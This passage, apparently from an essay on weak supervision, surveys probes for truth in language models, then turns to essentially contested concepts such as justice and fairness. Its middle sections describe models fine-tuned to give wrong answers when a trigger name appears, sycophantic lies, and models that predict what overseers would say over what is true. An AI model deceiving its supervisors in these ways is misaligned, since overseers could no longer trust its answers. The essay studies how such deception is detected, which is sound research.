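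*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) repeated the neighbour test with newer models. With ten neighbours among 1,024 items, two unrelated representations would score about 0.01. A language model and a vision model peaked at 0.143 on Wikipedia captions and passed 0.3 on more informative ones, while two language models reached about 0.5. On detailed captions, a language model's agreement with vision models rose with its score on tests of general knowledge and science. It did not rise significantly with its score on school maths problems, which test truths that are harder to see in a photograph.

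*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) finds that language models agree strongly on the overall arrangement of sentences but less on which sentences are closest to each other, roughly the reverse of the pattern between images and text. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that such studies can reach different conclusions because their measures define agreement differently. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the models are converging toward.

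*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar internal structure is not enough to show that models share a representation of reality. The objection is strongest for language models, because they learn from much the same text. If most of that text repeats a misconception, separately trained models will share it. Comparisons with vision models trained only on images avoid this problem, but they cover only what an image can show. Huh and colleagues themselves mention "I believe in the freedom of speech" as an idea that no image conveys. Their hypothesis therefore gives good reason to expect a shared representation of visible facts, but much less reason to expect a shared variable for truth.

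### Finding truth without labels

Researchers look for that variable directly by training probes on the activations. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without true/false labels. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

The method turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Is 37 + 15 equal to 52? Yes" and the same question followed by "No". It records the model's activations for both versions and subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and likewise for "No". This removes most of the difference due to the words themselves. A linear probe then turns each activation into a probability $p$ that the answer given is correct. Training minimizes the average over all pairs of

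$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2,$$

where $x^+$ is the "Yes" version and $x^-$ the "No" version. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is small when one of them is close to zero, which prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0.25.

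On ten varied language datasets, CCS did better than asking the model directly. But the loss is unchanged if the probe swaps "true" and "false" throughout, so telling them apart requires a little outside information. More seriously, the loss has no term for truth. If each question comes with a professor's opinion, a probe that gives 1 to the answer the professor favours and 0 to the other has zero loss, however often the professor is wrong.

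### Truth directions

An internal representation of truth is easier to find with labeled statements. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2024), Marks and Tegmark subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones and scored new statements along the resulting direction. This "truth direction" worked on topics and sentence structures outside the training data, and changing activations along it changed the model's answers. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) later tested whether the wording of the statements could explain this. A classifier that saw only the wording scored close to chance on most of the datasets and transferred to new datasets much less well than the probes did.

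Negation is a harder test. A probe trained on statements like "Paris is in France" may fail on "Paris is not in Australia". Bürger and colleagues, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), explained this with two directions. If $\tau$ is $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, and $s$ is $+1$ for affirmative statements and $-1$ for negated ones, the activation is roughly

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau s\, t_P,$$

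where $\mu$ is an average, $t_G$ is the general truth direction and $t_P$ is a direction that reverses under negation. A probe trained on affirmative statements points along $t_G + t_P$. Its score for a negated statement is then proportional to $\tau\,(|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2)$, so it calls true negations false whenever $t_P$ is the larger of the two.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that in layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC close to 1 on such statements and close to 0 on their negations. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is exactly backwards. The early-layer probe had apparently found something that coincides with truth only in sentences without "not". In the middle layers, the general truth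 direction became dominant, and the same kind of probe worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

### Across tasks and models

A general variable for truth should also work across different kinds of task. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple city statements transferred to negated and combined statements in later layers, but largely failed on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on the two-city version of this task scored only 0.57 on the five-city version. A probe trained on the five-city version scored 0.82, so the activations contained information about whether the longer statements were true, but in a different direction. Probes transferred better from sums to cities. One trained on sums with one operation reached 0.96 on the simple city tasks, and 1.0 when the model was prompted to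 judge correctness.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, got a more negative result on the related question of whether a probe can detect when a model's own answer is correct. They trained probes on seven sets of questions. Probes for general knowledge worked on one another's questions, but those for biology and mathematics mostly did not transfer. The probe directions for most pairs of sets had little in common, and a probe trained on six sets did substantially worse on the seventh than one trained on the seventh itself.

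Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile such results in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They argue that a model contains some directions that track truth across many domains and others that track it in only one. A single probe trained on all their domains performed well, even where probes trained on separate domains transferred poorly. This alone does not establish a general direction, since Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all their tasks did about as well as one made by adding up the separate probes. But Ying and colleagues could also isolate some general directions by selectively removing directions from the activations. The domain-specific directions influenced the model's behaviour more than the general ones did.

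*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary evidence that consistent truth directions appear only in more capable models. If so, a weak supervisor could lack a truth direction that its student has, and elicitation would be most useful in that case.

None of these tests compares separately trained models, so none bears directly on convergence. A probe cannot simply be moved from one model to another, because the same position in the list of activations means different things in each. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, whose activations have the same length. A probe for trivia questions from one model, applied directly to the other, scored 0.48, no better than guessing. Describing each activation by its similarity to the activations for 300 reference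 inputs raised the average score across models to 0.94, compared with 0.966 for probes trained and tested on the same model.

Another method fits a linear map $M$ from model B's activations to model A's, using texts unrelated to the concept under study. If $w_A$ is A's probe and $h_B$ is an activation in B, then

$$w_A \cdot (M h_B) = (M^{\top} w_A)\cdot h_B,$$

so $M^{\top} w_A$ is a probe for B. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) cautions that success shows only what the transferred direction does in the other model, not that the two representations are identical. Elicitation does not need them to be identical, so the trivia result is good evidence for convergence, but it comes from one pair of models that have probably read much of the same text. Some of the transferred probes also predicted what the model would answer rather than what was correct, and those scored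 at least 0.95 across models. Models may therefore share a variable for the expected answer as well as one for the right answer.

### Models that answer falsely on cue

To separate those two variables, researchers need a model that answers wrongly despite having the information to answer correctly. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 of these by fine-tuning eight models on each of twelve datasets. Each learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when the name was "Bob". On the addition dataset, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it labels 27 + 15 = 52 true and 27 + 15 = 42 false.

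Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on prompts with Alice's name, where the correct answer and the model's answer are the same. They then applied the probes to prompts with Bob's name, where the two differ. In the middle layers, the probes usually followed the correct answer. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. With easy training questions and hard test questions, it recovered 75 per cent, an AUROC of about 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

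The best method worked even when the model didn't need the correct answer to produce Bob's. In one dataset, the model had to judge whether one sentence implied another, and Bob's answer depended only on whether the second sentence contained a word like "not" or "never". The method recovered 86 per cent of the gap there, slightly more than the 81 per cent for addition, where Bob's mistake depends on the correct sum. One limitation is that all these models also learned to answer correctly for Alice, which encouraged them to keep the right answer available. Training only on flawed human labels might encourage this less.

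CCS did much worse. It recovered 54 per cent of the gap on hard questions when trained on Alice's easy ones, but only 15 per cent when trained on all the examples together, which is the intended way to use it. With both names in the data, the examples apparently differed in other ways that CCS could pick up instead of truth. The correct answer was present and readable, but it did not stand out enough for a method without labels to find it.

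### When another feature is more prominent

*Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) had already shown that when a prompt described a character's opinion, CCS could sort answers by whether they agreed with the character. Even irrelevant extra words could distort its results.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested a wider range of methods on more realistic data. Some used no labels, including CCS and a prompting method that produces labels about as accurate as ICM's with less compute. Others trained a probe with trusted labels on an easy task, deciding which of two numbers is larger, and applied it to a harder task.

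In one test, a model had to pick the correct solution to a school maths problem from two options. When the prompt included a statement that a professor favoured one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when one solution had extra punctuation, and within 2 points when one was in a different tense. The researchers suggest that the professor's view is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

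The clearest failure involved political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement had one label for factual correctness and another for left or right political leaning, and the two labels were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked for political leaning, every method returned labels that matched leaning more closely than correctness. The same happened when the prompt asked for factual correctness, except with some methods that combined many probes. News comments gave a similar result. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the labels from nearly all the methods matched toxicity at least as well as they matched explicitness.

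The political test used Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model that may not know many of the facts PolitiFact checks, so some of the failure may come from missing knowledge rather than low salience. But the prompt named the feature the researchers wanted, and most methods returned a different one, which would have been hard to notice without the fact-checkers' labels.

Canavan and colleagues also tested what happens when nearly all the training examples are of one kind. When at least 99 per cent of the sequences of computer commands were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 at recognizing malicious ones. It scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model and 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one.

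Their last test mixed maths solutions with political claims that have no objective answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give the political claims middling scores and keep its extreme scores for the maths. The researchers measured the share of the total variation in scores that came from variation among the maths solutions. This share would be 50 per cent if a method scored both groups alike and would approach 100 per cent if the political scores clustered in the middle. No method without trusted labels for the task reached 60 per cent, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. A user therefore cannot tell from the spread of scores whether a question has a settled answer, and a method may score a contested political claim as confidently as a maths solution.

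None of these experiments fine-tuned a model on weak labels, and labels should help. If a supervisor judges statements correctly 75 per cent of the time and the errors are unrelated to politics, truth fits 75 per cent of the labels and political leaning fits about half. But suppose the supervisor believes everything one party says and judges the other party's statements correctly. With equal numbers of true and false statements from each side, the labels are still 75 per cent correct, but they also match "comes from the favoured party" 75 per cent of the time, so they don't favour truth over political leaning. If leaning is already more salient to the model, training on these labels will probably elicit leaning. Another latent, "what this supervisor would say", fits every label.

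### What people would say

That latent is the human simulator from ARC's vault example. It agrees with the truth on nearly all the statements that people can label. Suppose people label 10,000 statements and get 200 wrong in ways the model can predict. A human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while a truthful model matches 9,800. If the 200 mislabeled statements are removed, both match all the remaining labels, and collecting more labels of the same kind does not separate them.

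To distinguish a truthful model from one that predicts what people would say, a supervisor needs cases where people would usually be wrong but the right answer is known, such as common misconceptions that experts have corrected. Even these cases don't rule out a model that predicts what an expert would say. That model differs from a truthful one only where experts are wrong too, which is where people would most want a truthful model.

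This problem is worse for language models. Pretraining rewards predicting text, true or not, so it puts strong pressure on every capable model to represent what people would say. Representing the truth helps only where the truth affects the text, as in worked sums and reports of experiments. By the standards of premise 2, human opinion is therefore also a good candidate for a convergent latent, and probably a more salient one than truth.

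Only some of the experiments favour the human simulator. The quirky models are encouraging, because the labels for Alice's prompts fitted both the correct answer and the model's own answer, and the probes mostly learned the correct one. Qiu, Carroll and Allen report another encouraging result in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They rewarded a model for answers that help to predict other models' answers, without using any known correct answers. Training on rewards from a 135-million-parameter model restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through malicious fine-tuning. But the effect of the professor's opinion shows how easily a person's view can displace the truth. Ying and colleagues also find that training a pretrained model to be a chat assistant makes its internal representation of sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear,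 less similar to its representations of other falsehoods. A probe that detects ordinary false statements may therefore miss sycophantic ones.

### Truth on the three conditions

The best-supported claim is that models contain readable information about whether simple statements are true, including when they have learned to say otherwise. The evidence is weaker for statements that take several steps to check, at least in the models of 2 to 9 billion parameters that Poulis and colleagues tested. More capable models may do better, and a linear probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form.

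There is good evidence that models converge on a shared representation of the world, but less evidence that they share a variable for truth. Even a single model seems to represent truth with several latents, some general and some specific to one kind of task. Separately trained models could still converge on the same set of latents, and if they do, we would expect the transfer seen between Llama and Mistral. But if some latents are task-specific, a correct label about a city may improve answers about other cities without improving answers in biology.

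Truth does worst on salience. A political leaning or a professor's opinion can be more salient than truth, and what people would say always competes with it. Weak labels can compensate for this when the supervisor's errors don't match the competing feature, but human supervisors' errors may well match what people would say.

Premise 2 therefore holds only in a weaker form. Capable models probably share latents for the truth of simple factual statements, and weak labels can sometimes elicit them. This narrows the contrast with values, because elicitation can also fail for facts that a model represents. If weak labels failed to elicit justice from a model, that alone would not show that the model has no latent for justice.

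## Essentially contested concepts

According to Premise 3, contested values have no latent comparable to the one for factual truth. Whether this is plausible depends partly on why people disagree about those values. If they disagree only because they are careless or badly informed, a capable model might learn the right answer despite the disagreement, much as it can when a supervisor makes random slips in arithmetic. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that some disagreements have a different source. Two people who dispute whether a picture is a work of art may not agree on what would make either of them right, as they would if they were disputing whether the artist used oils or tempera. Gallie thought that argument could not resolve some disputes about art, democracy or social justice, even though people on each side could have respectable arguments and evidence.

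### A championship without referees

Gallie starts with an invented sport, similar to skittles, in which every player bowls at a target. One team relies on speed, another on direction, and others on height, swerve or spin. No team can ignore the other qualities completely, since even a fast ball needs direction. Nobody keeps score, and there are no official judges. The champions are the team that plays the game best, and the title can change hands at any time.

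Each team has loyal supporters and tries to win over uncommitted fans. At any moment one team has the largest and loudest following, and everyone may admit that it is the "effective" champion. Supporters of the other teams still call their own team the true champion because they think it plays best. So the teams compete over how the title should be judged as well as over who holds it.

From this example Gallie draws seven conditions:

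1. The concept is *appraisive*. To call a team "the champions" is to credit it with a valued achievement. (Most concepts of this sort also describe, which makes them thick.)
2. The achievement is *internally complex*. Good bowling combines speed, direction and much else, although people praise the performance as a whole.
3. The achievement is *variously describable*. One person can rank speed above direction and another can do the reverse, and neither is being absurd.
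4. The achievement is *open*. Circumstances change what counts as doing well, and nobody can say in advance how. On a slow alley, the fast team may have to adapt its style, and its supporters may admire it all the more.
5. Each side uses the concept *against rival uses*. It knows that others reject its use, and it has some appreciation of their criteria.
6. All sides trace the concept to an *exemplar* whose authority they accept, such as a famous early team that each of them claims to follow.
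7. The *competition* plausibly keeps the exemplar's achievement alive and develops it as far as circumstances allow. The fast team might never have become so fast if it hadn't needed to attract supporters from the accurate one.

The first five conditions define an essentially contested concept. Gallie added the last two to distinguish it from a "radically confused" concept, which people would do better to split up or abandon.

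In a footnote, Gallie sketches why the first four conditions belong together. A library can arrange its books by subject or by date, and it would be silly to insist that either arrangement is correct, except as a matter of practical convenience. This example has complexity and various describability, but no praise. When people also use a classification to praise, they have a reason to fight for one ordering over another. Experience might still show that one ordering is better for everyone, but openness makes this unlikely, because a style that looks inferior today may show its merits when circumstances change.

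Democracy is one of Gallie's real examples. Some people think it is mainly the power of a majority to choose and remove governments. Others emphasize every citizen's equal chance of reaching political office, or continuous participation in public life. All of them can claim that their view comes from a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, including the French Revolution.

### Other ways to disagree about champions

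Most disagreements are not like this. Suppose two football fans disagree about which club are the champions. If one means the league and the other means the cup, "champions" is ambiguous, and the quarrel ends when they notice. If one has misread the league table, that fan is mistaken. If the title depended on whether a ball crossed the line, film of the match could settle it. If they disagree about whether a club that won four years ago are "recent" champions, "recent" is vague, and they can set the cutoff wherever it suits them.

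Waldron, in *Is the Rule of Law an Essentially Contested Concept (in Florida)?*, distinguishes contested concepts from vague ones by where people disagree. People who share a clear idea of democracy may be unsure whether a borderline country is a democracy. But people also disagree about the United States, which some consider a paradigm of democracy and others consider a poor example because it does too little to empower its worst-off citizens. A sharper boundary would not resolve this disagreement, which is about what belongs at the center of the concept.

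Gallie compares the rivalry between scientific theories with that between his teams. But scientists accept general methods for choosing between theories, so most theories are eventually decisively defeated. For example, geologists and physicists argued about the age of the Earth for much of the nineteenth century, and radioactive dating later settled the matter.

### Essential or only persistent

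The age of the Earth also shows that people can dispute a question for a long time without it being essentially contested. Waldron found that law reviews had applied Gallie's label to dozens of concepts, including bankruptcy, boycott and motherhood, often meaning only that people argue about them fiercely and endlessly. Waldron (2021) again warns against reading "essentially" as "very, very" in *The Rule of Law as an Essentially Contested Concept*.

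In Waldron's view, anyone who calls a concept essentially contested has to show that the contest improves people's understanding of the value in question. During the disputed Florida election of 2000, both parties appealed to the rule of law. One side thought that going to court embodied it, and the other thought that it required the litigation to end at some point. Someone who equates the rule of law with clear, fixed rules may be horrified to hear that endless litigation serves it, but may still understand it better after the argument. Waldron thinks this can happen even if everyone believes the phrase has one obvious meaning.

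But a dispute can improve understanding for a while and then end, so this test does not show that a dispute is permanent. Gallie's openness condition is a better argument for permanence, though it shows only that agreement is unlikely. Pennanen (2021) examines Gallie's thesis and its critics in *Essentially Contested Concepts* and concludes that attempts to make a firm case for such concepts have arguably failed. Whether a dispute is permanent may not matter much for weak supervision. A developer who has to write an answer key for questions about justice this year faces the same disagreement whether it will last thirty years or forever.

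### Concept and conception

To explain what people still share when they disagree about the center of a concept, the political philosopher John Rawls separated the concept of justice from conceptions of it. Seven Pillars Institute's *Justice, Concept of & Conception of* quotes his distinction, in which the concept is the role that principles of justice play in assigning rights and duties and in dividing up what society produces, and a conception is an interpretation of that role. People with different conceptions can agree, for example, that just institutions draw no arbitrary distinctions between persons, but disagree about which distinctions are arbitrary.

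In The New York Review of Books in 1972, Ronald Dworkin imagined a father who tells his children not to treat others unfairly. The father has some examples in mind, but he expects the children to apply the instruction to cases he never thought of. He also accepts that one of his own examples may be wrong. If a child convinces him that an act he considered fair was unfair, he will say that his instruction covered it all along. In Dworkin's terms, the father has appealed to the concept of fairness. He would have laid down a particular conception of it if he had told the children to decide hard cases as the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham would.

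For Dworkin, a group has the concept of fairness if its members recognize a special kind of wrong, such as a wrongful division of benefits and burdens, and agree on many standard cases. They have different conceptions of fairness if they explain those cases by different principles and therefore disagree about the hard ones. He also thought it a mistake to call an appeal to fairness vague, because adding detail to the father's instruction to be fair would turn it into a different instruction rather than a more precise one.

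The father is much like a weak supervisor, and his fallible examples are the labels. A student can then be said to outperform its supervisor on fairness when it corrects a label and the supervisor agrees after hearing the reasons. But the example assumes, as Dworkin says, that one conception is superior to another. Gallie does not assume this, because he thinks no general principle can decide which use is best.

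### Three children and a flute

Gallie treats social justice as a special case because he finds only two popular descriptions of it. The first is that people should be rewarded for merit. The second is that people should cooperate, and that everyone who does should receive the necessities of a worthwhile life. He finds both in the Gospels. In the parable of the talents, a master rewards the servants who made good use of his money, and in the parable of the vineyard, the owner pays latecomers the same wage as those who worked all day.

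Justice probably has more than two competing interpretations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* takes the best candidate for their shared core from Roman law, which defines justice as the will to give each person their due. What a person is due may depend on equality, desert or need, and existing law may give people claims that none of these principles supports.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen illustrated the conflict with an example that The New Republic's *The Ideal and the Real* retells. Three children want the same flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is the poorest and has no other toys, and Carla worked for a long time to make it. According to The Independent, a utilitarian would favour Anne, who would get the most pleasure from it; an economic egalitarian would favour Bob; and a libertarian would favour Carla.

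The people in the story agree on the facts, and none of them need be biased. Rawls argued that people who didn't know their own place in society would all choose the same two principles of justice. Sen doubted this, according to openDemocracy's *amartya sen and idea of justice*, and used the flute story to suggest that several competing principles can all be impartial. If he is right, removing self-interest from the labels would still leave more than one answer.

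The case fits Gallie's first five conditions well. "Just" is a term of praise, and whether it applies to a division depends on several considerations that people rank differently. New circumstances can change the ranking, as they might if Carla had made the flute from Bob's wood. But the example shows only that people can agree on the facts and still disagree about who should get the flute, and it leaves open whether one child has the best claim.

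### Equality of what?

Equality may look easier to judge than it is, because someone has to choose which quantity to compare before checking whether the amounts are equal. Sen asked which quantity should matter in his 1979 lecture "Equality of What?", and philosophers now call the answer the "currency" of equality.

Suppose two people share £40,000 a year, and one has to spend £6,000 of her share on a wheelchair and care. If each gets £20,000, their incomes are equal, but she has £14,000 left for everything else and he has £20,000. If she gets £23,000 and he gets £17,000, each has £17,000 left, but their incomes differ. No split makes them equal in both income and what they have left.

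Satisfaction is a third possible currency, but under that measure a cheerful person with a severe disability might qualify for no help. Sen preferred to compare what people are able to do, such as move about or take part in the life of their community. Someone who prefers another currency agrees with Sen about what "equal" means but disagrees about what justice requires us to equalize.

### When two kinds of fairness cannot both hold

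In these examples, one might still hope for a compromise that satisfies everyone. In risk scoring, arithmetic rules this out.

US courts use statistical tools to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, one such tool, COMPAS, had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating meant the same for both groups, because similar shares of black and white defendants with that rating went on to reoffend.

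Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how they fit together. Let $p$ be the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of high-risk people who reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high-risk. These definitions alone imply that

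$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Take two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| High-risk, and reoffend | 400 | 160 |
| High-risk, but do not reoffend | 100 | 40 |
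| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The tool wrongly flags one in five of the people in group A who do not reoffend, but only one in twenty in group B. Suppose an improved tool lowered group A's false positive rate to 0.05 with the same FNR. It would then flag 425 people in group A, of whom 400 would reoffend. The PPV would be 0.94 in group A and 0.80 in group B, so a flag would no longer indicate the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. All three measures can be equal only if there are no false positives. In the data Chouldechova used, the base rates were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants.

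*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that state a probability. The scores should be accurate within each group, so that about 30 per cent of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend. Reoffenders should also have the same average score in both groups, and so should non-reoffenders. A tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The theorem applies however the scores are computed, so a more intelligent model or a human judge would face the same limit.

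Part of the COMPAS dispute is about facts. Kleinberg and colleagues take reoffending to mean a future arrest, and arrests depend on policing as well as crime, so better data might change the base rates. But two people could accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether the tool is fair. The theorem does not establish which criterion fairness requires, or whether it requires either. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, relates such disagreements to older philosophical debates, for instance over whether to give everyone an equal chance of a benefit or to minimize harm to the least advantaged.

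### Does the contest need an agreed core?

Gallie's exemplar condition seems to undercut the rest of his account. If all sides accept the authority of one exemplar, they already agree about something central, and if they do not, it is hard to see why they are having one dispute and not several. Gallie had trouble with this himself, admitting that art has several independent traditions and naming no exemplar for social justice.

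Part of the difficulty disappears if the parties need to agree only that an exemplar is good, not why. Everyone can admire the same early team while disagreeing about whether its speed or its accuracy made it great. For cases with no exemplar, Waldron suggests that a shared problem can also unite a dispute. People have asked for about 2,500 years how laws could rule instead of men, and separation of powers, strict rules and independent courts are rival solutions. Justice has a shared problem too, since people make conflicting claims on things too scarce to satisfy everyone. David Hume thought that nobody would have dreamed of justice in a world of complete abundance. On Waldron's account the parties are still in the same dispute, but they share a question rather than an exemplar.

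### Relativism

If no argument can show that one use of a contested concept is best, any use may seem as good as another. The political theorist John Gray, whose objection Waldron discusses, wondered whether a contest that nobody can win makes sense.

Gallie answers with an example of someone who changes sides. A wavering supporter of the accurate team watches a brilliant performance by the fast team and is converted. The same performance slightly shakes more committed supporters of the accurate team, and even fans of more distant styles take notice. It has some force for all of them but is decisive only for the waverer, whose conversion can be more or less reasonable given where they started. Waldron adds that contestedness does not make every claim acceptable, since the claim that democracy is a living animal is simply false.

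This is a good answer to the charge that argument is pointless, but it does not remove relativism entirely. Gallie concedes that some differences of attitude, such as one group's original preference for speed, have no logical justification. He denies that there is an agreed method for finding the best use, which is weaker than denying that a best use exists. Similarly, there was a definite number of people alive on a given day in 1300, even though nobody can now find out what it was.

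### One concept or several

A critic may say that a concept with no agreed core is really several concepts under one word. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) describes how computer scientists, lawyers, social scientists and philosophers use "fairness" differently, and distinguishes these uses partly by what each group contrasts with fairness. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) extends the worry to conversations with language models, where a user and a model may use "fairness" in different senses.

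We can test the objection by giving each meaning its own word. Let "P-fair" mean that a high-risk rating predicts equally well in both groups, and let "E-fair" mean that the error rates are equal. ProPublica and Northpointe could then agree that COMPAS was P-fair and not E-fair. That would end the dispute if "fair" were merely ambiguous, but they could still disagree about whether a court should use the tool, and each would probably want to call the other's criterion an inadequate account of fairness.

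The critic can reply that the remaining disagreement is about what to do. Pennanen moves partway toward this view, locating essential contestability in how people use certain concepts to persuade one another rather than in a special structure of the concepts themselves. On the other side, *What Is Fairness?* (2022) argues that the different approaches share a basic concept, the equality of people with respect to the matter at hand. This fits the risk scores surprisingly well. P-fairness compares people who received the same rating, while E-fairness compares people who behaved the same way afterwards. Both apply the shared concept by treating equals equally, but they differ over who the equals are, so the concept does not determine which of them to use.

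### What the labels could point to

If the critic is right that "fair" stands for several concepts, premise 3 is doubtful, because each concept may be as definite as a factual variable. Whether a tool is E-fair can be settled by counting, so consistent labels for E-fairness would correspond to an exact property. But not everyone who uses the word "fair" would share that concept, and pooling labels from people with different concepts would mix several tasks together.

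According to Rawls and Dworkin, people who disagree about a contested value still share the concept and its standard cases. A capable model has probably read about enough of these cases to represent them well, and weak labels might elicit that knowledge. The student could then correct a supervisor who mislabels a clear case of favouritism. The shared concept does not help decide who should get the flute, because each child's claim rests on a different conception. If Dworkin is right that one conception is superior, the labels may also be flawed evidence of a conception that nobody has yet stated correctly. It is unclear whether a model would represent that conception.

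On Waldron's account, the labels share a problem. They might make one proposed solution stand out more, but understanding the problem does not make that solution right.

Gallie's exemplar would give the labels a more substantial target, such as a tradition of democratic reform that a model can know in detail. But under his openness condition, a person's proper use of such a concept in one situation is no sure guide to their next proper use in another. Unlike the answer to an arithmetic problem, the right answer about what is democratic can change with circumstances. So even if a supervisor belongs to one party and labels consistently, a latent that fits everything the party has called democratic so far could give the wrong answer in a new case. The party itself might not know the right answer until it had argued about that case.

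## Thick concepts and whether their use follows a learnable pattern

If Gallie is right about openness, all of a party's past uses of "democratic" may be a poor guide to how it should use the word next. Some philosophers make a similar claim about evaluative words in general, including everyday ones such as "cruel" and "kind". They think cruel acts have nothing in common except that they are cruel. If they are right, it is hard to say what a model could represent that would let it recognise a new case of cruelty from labeled examples.

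### Thick and thin concepts

Thick concepts, such as cruelty, both describe and evaluate, while thin concepts, such as good, right and ought, evaluate without describing much. Calling an act cruel implies that somebody suffered or was likely to, whereas calling it wrong reveals very little about what happened. Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), gave coward, lie, brutality and gratitude as examples of thick concepts. These concepts guide action, because the fact that an act would be cowardly often gives someone a reason not to do it. Whether they apply also depends on the facts of the situation, so people who have learned a thick concept can usually agree on whether it fits a new case.

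Some concepts are hard to classify as thick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, it may be vague whether "honest" evaluates at all or only describes. "Just" is a borderline case between thick and thin. The philosophers Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka suggest that to call a distribution just is to say that it is good because of certain properties it has as a distribution, without specifying which ones. Their analysis of a courageous act is more specific. It is a good act in which someone accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods that outweigh the harm. If we hear that a firefighter was courageous, we know roughly what kind of thing happened, but if we hear that the flute went to the child with the best claim in justice, we can't tell whether that was Anne, Bob or Carla. "Fair" is about as thin as "just" when it describes a division,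 but thicker when it describes a trial, since a fair trial has to let both sides speak.

### Description and attitude

R. M. Hare thought a thick word combines a description with an evaluation, and that in words such as "tidy" and "industrious" the description comes first. If so, the two should be separable. Croom retells Allan Gibbard's example of a tribe, the Kumi, who call some acts "gopa", in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*. The Kumi first observe that someone has killed an outsider in the face of danger, and then they glory in the act. A visitor horrified by the killing could still learn exactly when the Kumi would use the word.

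If all thick words worked like "gopa", they would pose no special problem for weak supervision, because a model would need a latent only for the description and could ignore the judgment of glory.

John McDowell argued that this separation is not always possible. If it were, someone could learn which acts a community calls courageous without trying to understand why the community admires them, which McDowell found implausible. Suppose we describe courage as strength and determination in the face of conflict. Croom imagines a person who wants to read in peace in a hospital and slaps every crying baby to silence it. This takes determination, but it isn't courageous. We could require the determination to be "appropriate", but that would put an evaluation back into the description.

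A defender of Hare could look for a better description of courage. Requiring personal risk would exclude the baby-slapper, who runs none, without any value judgment. But it would also count someone who drives at twice the speed limit for fun as courageous. To exclude the driver, we have to say that the aim must be worth the risk, and people who disagree about which aims are worthwhile will then disagree about who is courageous.

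Elstein and Hurka accept this and still think the concept has separable parts. On their analysis, one of the parts is the thin concept "good", so an outsider who knows only the descriptive part can't predict how the community will use the word. McDowell's argument therefore counts against the idea that a description alone determines where a thick word applies, but it doesn't show that description and evaluation can't be separated.

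The outsider in McDowell's argument also makes no attempt to see things as the community does. Williams allowed that an insightful observer can anticipate how people use a concept without sharing their values, if they grasp its point in imagination. A language model is probably closer to this observer than to McDowell's outsider, because its training text contains people's explanations of why they admire some acts and despise others, as well as descriptions of the acts.

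### The case for shapelessness

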